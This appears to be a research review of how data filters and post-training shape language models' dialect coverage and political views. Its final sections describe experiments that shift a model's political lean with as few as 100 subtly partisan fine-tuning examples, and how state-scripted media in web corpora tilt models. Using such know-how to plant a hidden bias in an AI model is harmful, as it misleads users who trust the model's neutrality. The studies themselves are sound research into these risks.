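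According to the audit's best-known figures, the list removed 42% of documents labeled as African American English and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned English. The labels came from an automatic detector developed on tweets. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English checked C4 documents that the same detector had labeled as being in their dialect. Even where the detector's confidence was at least 90%, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of the documents. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. The 42% figure therefore applies to documents the detector labeled as African American English, which include a good deal of other text.

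Deas and colleagues also have evidence that does not rely on artists' names. They used a second tool that looks for grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found each of the dialect's constructions less often in the version of C4 made with the list. They also question whether more text in the dialect is always better. By their annotators' ratings, more than a quarter of the C4 texts in the dialect may be unsuitable for a model to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes. However, the annotators, who were native speakers, hardly agreed on which texts those were.

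More recent audits of harm filters have found similar side effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe on real text. Like the invented abuse filter, these filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even scarcer in the data.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested C4's word list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. The list flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates are high because the comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they do not measure how often the list would flag an ordinary sentence about transgender people. A different list,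 made up of slurs, flagged 3.5% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 5.7% of those that mentioned cisgender people, because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the share would probably be lower in a random sample. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model flagged as toxic or demeaning.

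### Scoring pages for educational value

Many developers now describe the text they want in words and have a language model apply the description. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus from the AI company Hugging Face. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that had already passed a series of simpler filters. They wanted to score every page with Llama 3, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, but running so large a model over the whole corpus would have cost too much. They used distillation instead, which means training a small model to reproduce a large model's output:

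1. Llama 3 read 460,000 random pages and gave each a score from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. A much smaller model turned each page into a list of numbers that represent its content.
3. The team fitted a linear formula that predicts Llama 3's score from those numbers, using 410,000 of the pages.
4. On the other 50,000 pages, the team compared the formula's decisions to keep or drop a page with Llama 3's and got an F1 score of 82%.
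5. The team ran the small model and the formula over all of FineWeb, rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored 3 or more.

In the fourth step, the team treated Llama 3's ratings as the correct answers, so the 82% measures how well the small model copies Llama 3. It doesn't show that either model can recognise a good lesson.

The value judgment is written out in the prompt Llama 3 used to score pages on how useful they would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". The team chose these levels so that Llama 3 would not favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers. A page gets its third point if it suits educational use, introduces ideas relevant to school curricula and is coherent. The fifth point requires, among other things, that the page contain nothing complex, and none of the criteria mentions accuracy.

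The threshold matters as much as the prompt. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb, while a threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion.

Penedo and colleagues found that their filter raised the share of pages on education, history, culture and politics, and lowered the share on business, entertainment and travel. They also trained one model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, then measured how well each predicted other kinds of text. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at general web pages and at tweets in African American English. It was also worse at text from 4chan and Gab, two platforms known for abuse, which many people would count as an advantage. Deas and colleagues found that African American English made up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about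 thirty times less, although both figures depend on the doubtful detector.

### Does the score measure education or style?

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this by changing the style of documents but not their content. They took 100,000 random documents from FineWeb and had the language model Qwen 2.5 rewrite each one as a Wikipedia-style article. They told it to keep every fact, add none, and stay within about 10% of the original length. Three educational classifiers, the FineWeb-Edu one and two from Nvidia, then scored both versions.

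| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Share that rose from 2 or below to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last column. Its abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its body gives 6% and assigns the higher figure to NemoCurator Mixtral. The table follows the body, which reports the results in detail. For comparison, the FineWeb-Edu filter keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text overall.

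One example is a review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The original, written in the first person, scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which has a heading and says that "a user" prepared the tea, scored 2.76. That rounds up to 3, which would get it into FineWeb-Edu, even though it teaches a child nothing more than the original does. The GPT-3 filter also gave lower scores to first-person writing, although it was built with a completely different method.

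Part of the rise has an innocent explanation. The prompt rewards coherent writing, and rewriting a messy page can make it easier to learn from. But this cannot explain the tea review, and average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

Three master's students also rated each of 100 documents using the same prompt. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below a large Llama model's, so some of the error probably comes from that model rather than from the small one that copies it. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

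Other classifiers have picked up different accidental cues. The GPT-3 filter favoured long texts, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to prefer short ones, because the examples of good text happened to be shorter than the examples of bad text.

Developers have since used the FineWeb-Edu prompt for other languages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) used both the English prompt and a translation to choose Arabic pages, and *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used the prompt for German. Both projects chose to adopt an English-language description of what is useful in a primary school, though schools in Riyadh or Berlin might have written a different one. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found the concept of overall quality too ambiguous to rate and instead trained separate classifiers for educational, scientific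 and toxic content.

### What better test scores justify

The usual defence of these filters is that they produce more accurate models. Penedo and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. The filtered data raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Training is expensive, so a developer who wants a model that can answer such questions has a good reason to use the filter. The result also held in the Arabic project, where the educational classifier kept less text than its rival but produced the more accurate model.

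But the filter selects pages that resemble school lessons, and MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, so it is not surprising that the scores rose. Penedo and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 because it best balanced scores on these tests with scores on others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. They acknowledge that they used small models and only academic tests, and did not check how the models behave after post-training.

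Better scores also don't show that the filter ranks readable pages correctly. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* concludes that such classifiers help because they remove bad text, and that the text they keep doesn't particularly resemble the examples of good text. If so, a developer might get much of the benefit by deleting spam and broken pages, without ranking an encyclopedia article above a home inspector's blog.

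Which filter works best can depend on the tests used to compare them. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, looked at pages that a standard quality score had ranked just below the top tier. A model trained only on those pages whose content does not go out of date did better at code and reasoning than one trained on the unfiltered top tier. Nearly 89% of the pages the researchers classed as highly time-sensitive were news or editorials, the kind of text that the GPT-3 filter had ranked near the top.

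Varshney and colleagues also tried keeping only "completely universal" pages, those not tied to any culture or place. This improved results in mathematics and coding but slightly worsened them on MMLU, which they attribute to its questions on law, social science and regional history. A developer who tested only mathematics and coding would not have noticed any harm from removing local culture from the corpus. Similarly, none of the tests in these studies measure whether a model has become worse at understanding a rural teenager or an Asian shopkeeper writing in English.

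The evidence for cultural effects is much stronger than the evidence that quality filters push a corpus politically left or right. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that filtering seemed to make little difference to the overall political content of several large corpora. But it compared finished corpora, so a single filter might still shift the balance undetected.

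## Do a model's opinions follow the make-up of its training data?

That comparison of finished corpora was part of a larger study. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron and colleagues counted left-leaning and right-leaning documents in the training data of three families of open models, asked the models to respond to policy statements, and checked whether the answers matched the data. They picked families whose training sets do not overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon2 (trained on the RefinedWeb corpus) and Pythia (trained on the Pile).

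### Counting political documents

The team drew a uniform random sample of about 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, and about 200,000 from most of the other sets. It left out code, mathematics and text in languages other than English. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, neutral or right. The team prompted them to consider vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), the positions a text supports and the facts it omits, and described the two sides in terms of the main US parties. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the document counted for that side. If they chose opposite sides, the team used Gemma's label.

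| Training set | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
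| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

In every set, only a few per cent of the text is political, and more of that text leans left than right. The labels contain errors, though. On 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a small set of documents from Dolma, they found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Because the models missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents, the true left-to-right ratios may be higher than the table shows.

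Neutral documents mislabelled as taking a side could push the ratios either way. The models assigned a side to 14% of the neutral news articles. Most neutral documents in a corpus have nothing to do with politics and are easier to recognise as neutral, but there are so many of them that mislabelling 1% would account for about a sixth of Dolma 3's political total.

As a second check, the team looked at the documents' sources, using a list of 94 popular US news outlets. In Dolma 3, 85% of the documents from these outlets came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) count as left-leaning, so most of this imbalance was already in the list.

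### Matching the data to the answers

To compare training data with a model's answers, Ceron and colleagues needed to measure both on the same scale. They chose eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, migration, and law and order, and had GPT-5.4 mini decide whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. A corpus's stance on an issue is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. On 200 hand-labelled documents, GPT-5.4 mini's precision averaged 78% and its recall 84%. Some issues were hard even for the two human annotators, who agreed closely about the environment but only moderately about government spending.

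To test the models, the team used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, which help voters find the party closest to their views. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. Models often change their answer when the wording changes, so the researchers used six versions of each statement, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 sets of instructions, making 72 wordings per statement, and sampled 30 answers to each wording. A model that agrees with everything gets a stance near zero, because its agreement with a statement and with its negation cancel out.

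Across seven pairings of a model with a training set, the stances of the data and the models had an average correlation of 0.88. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue. The five pairings that involve versions of Olmo 3 have correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. Falcon2's correlation is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's is 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the team attributes to the model's many invalid answers.

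Even the high correlations are weak evidence that a model follows its corpus issue by issue. The team codes support for four of the policies as left-leaning and support for the other four as right-leaning. On balance, all the training sets favour the first four and oppose the rest, and the models broadly do the same. That pattern alone produces a high correlation. By the published counts, a hypothetical model that fully supported the four left-leaning policies and fully opposed the other four would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than the real Falcon2's. The figure of 0.88 therefore shows mainly that the data and the models lean the same way.

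The correlation between models and their training corpora is also weak evidence that a model follows its own corpus rather than some other one, because the stances in different pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon2's correlation with RefinedWeb, and RefinedWeb's with Dolma 3, together imply that Falcon2 has a correlation of at least 0.7 with Dolma 3, which it never trained on. Ceron and colleagues call their findings "associative rather than causal", and do not claim that changing the data would change the models in proportion.

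### How much of the balance comes from the web itself

Perhaps the study's most useful result for anyone who chooses training data is that all four pretraining corpora leaned the same way on all eight issues, even though different teams built them with different filters. Developers' ordinary choices about quality filters thus seem to affect political direction less than what people have put on the web.

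The choices may still affect how strong the lean is. RefinedWeb and the Pile differed significantly from the two Olmo 3 corpora on foreign policy and free-market economics, and on free-market economics one pair's stance was roughly twice as strong as the other's. The study's figures work out to 2.75 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the previous Olmo corpus, compared with 1.77 in Dolma 3. Ceron and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it suggests that data recipes from the same institute can produce noticeably different ratios.

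The web's make-up also depends on who has the means and motive to publish. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl, for text that closely matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or distributed. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have kept most of the matches.

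State media's share can be larger in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts it at up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. A developer who accepts the web's existing balance therefore accepts one partly shaped by some governments' publishing campaigns.

### Experiments that change the data

To show that training data causes a model's opinions, researchers have to change the data and hold everything else constant. Ideally they would train a large model from scratch several times on different mixtures, but Waight and colleagues consider this too expensive. Researchers instead take a finished base model and continue its pretraining on extra text.

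Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested this on two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words). They collected six similarly sized corpora of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit, and removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful. They then gave the models the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

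The left-leaning corpora generally moved the models left, and the right-leaning ones moved them right. In the largest reported shift, left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, about six points towards the liberal end. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.61 on the economic one, while the news corpora moved it by 0.64 and 0.90. Feng and colleagues tried to produce an extreme model by adding more partisan text and repeating it more often, but the scores stayed well short of either end.

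The extra training also affected tasks that don't involve giving an opinion. When the team fine-tuned the altered RoBERTa models to detect hate speech, those trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting abuse of Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-leaning text tended to be better at detecting abuse of white people. The differences were mostly a few percentage points or less.

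The experiment supports a causal link, since only the added text differed between versions of the same model. It is less useful for estimating the size of the effect in current chatbots, which are far larger and go through post-training. The Political Compass is also a weak test, and Feng and colleagues note that critics fault its unclear scoring, vague statements and libertarian bias.

The newer experiment by Waight and colleagues has a better comparison group. They continued pretraining Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave each version the same English post-training and asked it about China's leaders and institutions.

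After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or general web text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered that China is a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no, citing the "people's democracy". Since the two news sets covered the same events, the scripting seems to have had an effect beyond that of training on more Chinese news.

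The 80% measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. Llama 2 started with very little Chinese text, so 6,400 documents probably had more effect than they would have had in English, where the model had already been trained on a vast amount of text.

The researchers could not repeat the experiment on commercial models, so they looked for signs of the same effect. On the study's companion website, Waight and colleagues report that nine annotators compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. The researchers also looked at 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. When asked in that language, models were more favourable to the country's government where the press was less free.

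These results fit the idea that state media in the training data shaped the models, but other causes could contribute. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects its choice of data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences in a closed model. This problem is most serious when comparing models from different developers. Comparing one model's answers in two languages avoids some of it, though post-training may also differ between languages.

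### What post-training adds

Pretraining text cannot fully explain a chatbot's opinions, because post-training can change them. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared base and post-trained models using OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They recorded the probability that each of nine models assigned to each answer and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

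The score for one question is 1 − W / (N − 1), and the overall score is the average across all questions. N is the number of answer options, and W is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's probability would have to move to match the group's answers. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If a group splits evenly between the first two and the model always picks the second, half the probability has to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the score is 0.83.

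The base models' answers came closest to those of people who were moderate, had lower incomes and were Protestant or Catholic. Most of OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, educated and well-off people. The base model davinci had a match score of 0.773 with conservatives and 0.774 with liberals, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.683 and 0.721. The later model matched both groups less well, but the drop was larger for conservatives. Text-davinci-003 often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas even people in the same party disagree with one another. OpenAI published few details of these models, so they may differ in more than post-training. A post-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, still resembled the base models, which suggests that post-training does not automatically shift a model leftward.

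These findings are in tension with those of Ceron and colleagues, whose base models already leaned left on most issues. The two studies used models from different years and measured different things. Ceron and colleagues measured support for policies from European election campaigns, while the other study measured resemblance to American survey respondents. Base models are also bad at answering questionnaires, and one that spreads its probability almost evenly over the options will look moderate whatever its training text contained. This might explain part of the disagreement, but neither study tests it.

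Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through post-training to see when their views changed. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two popular sets of example answers, WildChat (ChatGPT conversations, which the Olmo team also used) or Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers). At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answers supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

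The models' views changed early in training, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised support for immigration by 0.15. The answers in the two datasets differ in the same way. Of the sampled answers on the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and probably gave little thought to immigration.

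Preference tuning on two standard datasets changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal, but the changes they report vary in size. On climate change, two of the three methods they tried raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. On abortion, most changes were about 0.1 or less.

They attribute the generally small effect of preference tuning to the data. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style or length. To test this explanation, they wrote pairs of answers for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. Another method, PPO, barely changed the model's support because it strongly penalises departures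 from the earlier model. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's views considerably if the paired answers differ in values and the method allows it.

This also affects how to read the ratio of 4.46 for Olmo 3's preference pairs. If both answers in a pair lean left to the same degree, DPO gets little political signal from the pair, even though it adds to the count of left-leaning documents. The ratio of 6.28 for the example answers matters more, because the model learns to imitate those directly. Many of those answers came from other language models such as GPT-4.1, so the imbalance partly reflects how earlier chatbots tended to answer.

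Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so their results are compatible with Ceron and colleagues' view that pretraining already sets the direction of a model's opinions. In Olmo 3, the base model and all the later versions took the same sides but differed in how strongly they did so. Pretraining may supply the range of positions and a weak tendency toward one side, while the example answers may determine whether and how firmly the assistant takes a side.

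*The Neutral Mask* (2026) provides some evidence for this division of labour. The researchers found directions in a base model's internal numbers that corresponded to partisan policy positions, then shifted the internal numbers of both the base model and its post-trained version along them. The base model wrote partisan text, while the post-trained model continued to write balanced text. The researchers conclude that the partisan structure is still present in the post-trained model, despite its neutral output. They cite an internal partisan score that changed by the same amount in both models, but their formula guarantees that result. The difference in the text is better evidence. It shows that post-training changed what the model expresses, but it doesn't show how much of the old structure remains.

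### Does training for truth move a model leftward?

Developers also train models to be accurate, which might make them lean left as a side effect. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this with reward models, which score answers so that a later training stage can reinforce the better ones. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, covering school science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts, and removed the few examples with political content. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one.

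In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. One explanation is that the left-leaning statements in the test are more often true, or more often rest on true claims. This is plausible for climate change, where the preference for the left-leaning side was strong. If it were the whole explanation, a developer could not remove the lean without making the model less accurate.

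The results on other topics make that unlikely. The models trained for truth also preferred the left-leaning side on labour unions, but the right-leaning side on taxes and the death penalty. Facts are relevant to all of these topics, but facts alone can't settle whether a state should execute murderers. The models had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets and with one side or the other in the political pairs.

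Fulay and colleagues looked for such a feature in the style of the statements. They trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words, reasoning that if it showed the same lean, wording was probably the cause. It showed the lean on the dataset of everyday facts, which language models had written, but not on the other three. The political statements are another possible source of error, because GPT-3.5 wrote all of them and may have made one side sound more factual. The researchers do not settle on a cause. They also tested only reward models, so it is uncertain how much of the lean would carry over to a finished chatbot.

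The truth explanation may be compatible with the one based on training data. A base model could have learned from its corpus that some political positions often appear near scientific or carefully sourced writing. Training it to prefer truth might then also raise its scores for those positions, even where they are matters of value. Fulay and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn in pretraining how politicised certain subjects are. In that case the political lean would still come from the make-up of the corpus, and a different mixture of text might weaken it without reducing accuracy.

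## How few examples does it take to change a model's political lean?

Bhatia and colleagues used 9,453 pairs of answers to change the views in what a model wrote about immigration. Another team used only 100 examples about gender and sexuality to shift Llama-2-7B well to the left or right on two other subjects, the economy and race. OpenAI had already used only 80 examples to change how GPT-3 answered sensitive questions, though it was not trying to move the model left or right.

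### Eighty answers for GPT-3

In 2021 GPT-3 was still a base model, and it could answer a question about Muslims with a tirade against Islam. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the company's researchers developed a general procedure while working on a customer's request for respectful answers. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, by Solaiman and Dennison, describes the procedure step by step.

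The researchers first chose eight sensitive categories, including health, relationships, injustice and political opinion, and wrote down what the model should do in each. On politics, it should be nonpartisan except where human rights or the law were at stake, and it should oppose interference with democratic processes. They then wrote questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. For "What makes a person beautiful?", they gave the writer an outline explaining that beauty depends on personal preference. The answer describes how standards differ between people, cultures and generations. The training set contained the questions and answers, but not the outlines or the written positions.

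The first 70 questions were on broad subjects such as history, science and government policy. After a round of testing, the researchers added ten more on categories where the model was still weak. The complete set took up about 120 kilobytes, roughly one part in five million of the 570 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-3. (OpenAI gives the share as 0.000000211%, but that figure is the fraction itself. As a percentage it is about 0.00002%.)

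Solaiman and Dennison chose 70 examples after pilot runs with the largest GPT-3 model. The model's punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. The pilot therefore shows how many examples it takes to teach a form of answer, which may differ from the number it takes to teach a value.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other copies of GPT-3 on a control set of 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They asked every model 40 new questions and collected three answers to each. Without knowing which model had produced an answer, three people rated it from 1 (does not match the written position at all) to 5 (matches it best). For the largest model, the average rating across the eight categories rose from 2.9 to 3.9. Its rating in the political category rose from 2.38 to 3.58, while its rating in the terrorism category rose only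 from 3.26 to 3.47. On 12 of 18 tests of skills such as arithmetic and word puzzles, the model's score changed by less than about one percentage point.

Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the model must have generalised. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that it drew on pretraining text that already expressed the desired values. They add that the same method could in theory make the model support nearly any position, because the pretraining text was so varied. They tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the method worked best on the largest.

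The control models improved less, so good prose alone cannot explain the gain. But the control passages were not answers to questions, and a base model that rambles will get a low rating whatever values its text expresses. Some of the gain therefore probably came from learning to answer questions at all. Training on equally well-written answers with the opposite values would have separated this effect from the effect of the values. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that comparison for future work.

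### Whose values did OpenAI choose?

Solaiman and Dennison chose the positions themselves and justified them mainly with US and international human rights law, the perspective they said they felt able to represent. OpenAI also cites Western movements for equality, such as the US civil rights movement. Neither source claims the values are universal.

The law supports some of the positions much better than others. Laws against abuse are a good reason for a model to tell a child to seek help, but no law establishes that beauty is subjective. The researchers defend that position by arguing that promoting a single standard of beauty could reinforce unhealthy or "imperialist" ideals. The rule to be nonpartisan also needs interpretation. One test question is whether two men should be allowed to marry. It falls under injustice, a category where the model should oppose discrimination, so a rater following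 the guide would presumably prefer a yes. Some religious conservatives would call that taking a side. Solaiman and Dennison write that "lack of a position is still a position", so they accept that they could not avoid taking positions.

Another test question was why prisons are full of Black and Brown people. The original GPT-3 began with a joke and then condemned a system that locks people up "by the millions". The fine-tuned model attributed the disparity to poverty, which it traced to slavery. The researchers criticise the second answer for not mentioning systemic racism in the criminal justice system, a criticism many conservatives would reject. The fine-tuned answer is arguably less left-wing than the original, even though the fine-tuned model follows the written positions more closely overall. The ratings measure how well an answer fits those positions, so they do not show which way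 GPT-3 moved politically.

The positions were only part of what shaped the result. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) argues that anyone using this approach must also consider the values of the engineers, the people who write the answers and those who evaluate the output. About three-quarters of the PALMS raters were white, and none was over 54. One of the researchers wrote the first version of the training answers, but the resulting model wrote worse and seemed more biased, so the team hired a professional. OpenAI's data policy prevented the team from publishing the 70 broad questions and answers, so outsiders cannot check whether the answer to one of them, "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?", blames zoning rules, developers or something else.

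The researcher David Rozado later fine-tuned openly political models, which he called LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) cites them as examples of how partisan training data can shift a model's views.

### A thousand answers on one subject

The most detailed experiment on set size is in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether partisan answers on one subject would also change a model's views on others. Starting from the survey questions in OpinionQA, the researchers had GPT-4 write about 1,000 questions on each of six subjects (guns and crime, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science). GPT-4 then wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer to each question. On requiring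 a licence to buy any firearm, for example, it compared the licence to a driving licence in the left-leaning answer. In the right-leaning one, it cited the Second Amendment and argued for enforcing existing laws instead. The researchers told GPT-4 to convey the viewpoint subtly, without naming it.

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on the answers for one subject and one side at a time, producing 24 models. They first removed training questions that also touched on any of the other five subjects. Every model then answered questions on all six, and GPT-4 labelled the answers left, neutral or right. The researchers used the lean score described earlier, which runs from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). Their test prompt told the model to answer from a distinct political leaning, so the scores show which side it took when asked to choose one.

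These are the scores before and after training on right-leaning answers about race:

| Test subject | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (training subject) | −0.83 | +0.51 | −0.82 | +0.69 |
| Guns and crime | −0.06 | +0.39 | −0.11 | +0.83 |
| Economy | −0.66 | +0.68 | −0.78 | +0.84 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | +0.12 | −0.85 | +0.45 |
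| Immigration | −0.02 | +0.09 | −0.29 | +0.78 |
| Science | 0.00 | +0.16 | −0.52 | +0.35 |

GPT-3.5 went from leaning left on all six subjects to leaning right on all six. On subjects absent from the training data, the right-leaning training sets shifted Llama-2-7B rightward by an average of 0.54 and GPT-3.5 by about 1.2, calculated from the published figures. The left-leaning sets shifted them leftward by 0.42 and 0.32, respectively. The models had less room to move left, so these smaller shifts don't show that they were harder to move in that direction. Llama-2-7B, for example, started at −0.83 on race, and the lowest possible score is −1.

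The effect did not appear in every test. Chen and colleagues illustrate their finding with a model that learns right-leaning answers about immigration and then moves right on guns. GPT-3.5 moved right on guns by 0.75, but Llama-2-7B moved left, from −0.06 to −0.25. Training Llama-2-7B on right-leaning answers about guns also left its immigration score unchanged.

The scores on the training subject itself are less informative because the test includes questions that the model trained on, but they show how closely a model can copy its examples. GPT-4 judged only 43% of the supposedly right-leaning training answers about gender to be right-leaning, and 49% to be neutral. After training on them, Llama-2-7B gave 43% right-leaning and 48% neutral answers about gender. On all six subjects, the share of its answers with each label was within about two percentage points of the share in its right-leaning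 training set. GPT-3.5 sometimes leaned further right than its examples. GPT-4 judged 53% of the supposedly right-leaning training answers about race to be right-leaning, compared with 71% of the answers GPT-3.5 gave about race after training on them.

To check whether the models had only picked up phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan, Chen and colleagues gave all the altered models the Political Compass questions and had a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, label the answers. Every shift was in the intended direction. GPT-3.5's rightward shifts were still large, between 0.63 and 0.89, but Llama-2-7B's were only 0.03 to 0.34. The result for GPT-3.5 is therefore more robust than the one for Llama-2-7B, at least for rightward training.

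Chen and colleagues conclude from this and a further comparison of four models that larger models are easier to shift. Their evidence is weaker than that in PALMS, where all eight models came from one family. GPT-3.5 differs from Llama-2-7B in much more than size, and the team had to assume that GPT-3.5 was larger. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are a fairer comparison because they share training data, and the 13B model shifted less overall. The team attributes this to the 13B model's strong initial leftward lean.

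### A hundred examples, or one in fifty

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on sets of 100, 500 and about 1,000 answers about gender, then tested it on the economy, race and immigration. Training on 100 left-leaning examples brought the scores on the economy and race close to −1, and using 500 added little. With 100 right-leaning examples, both scores moved clearly to the right, and larger sets moved them further, but by less with each increase.

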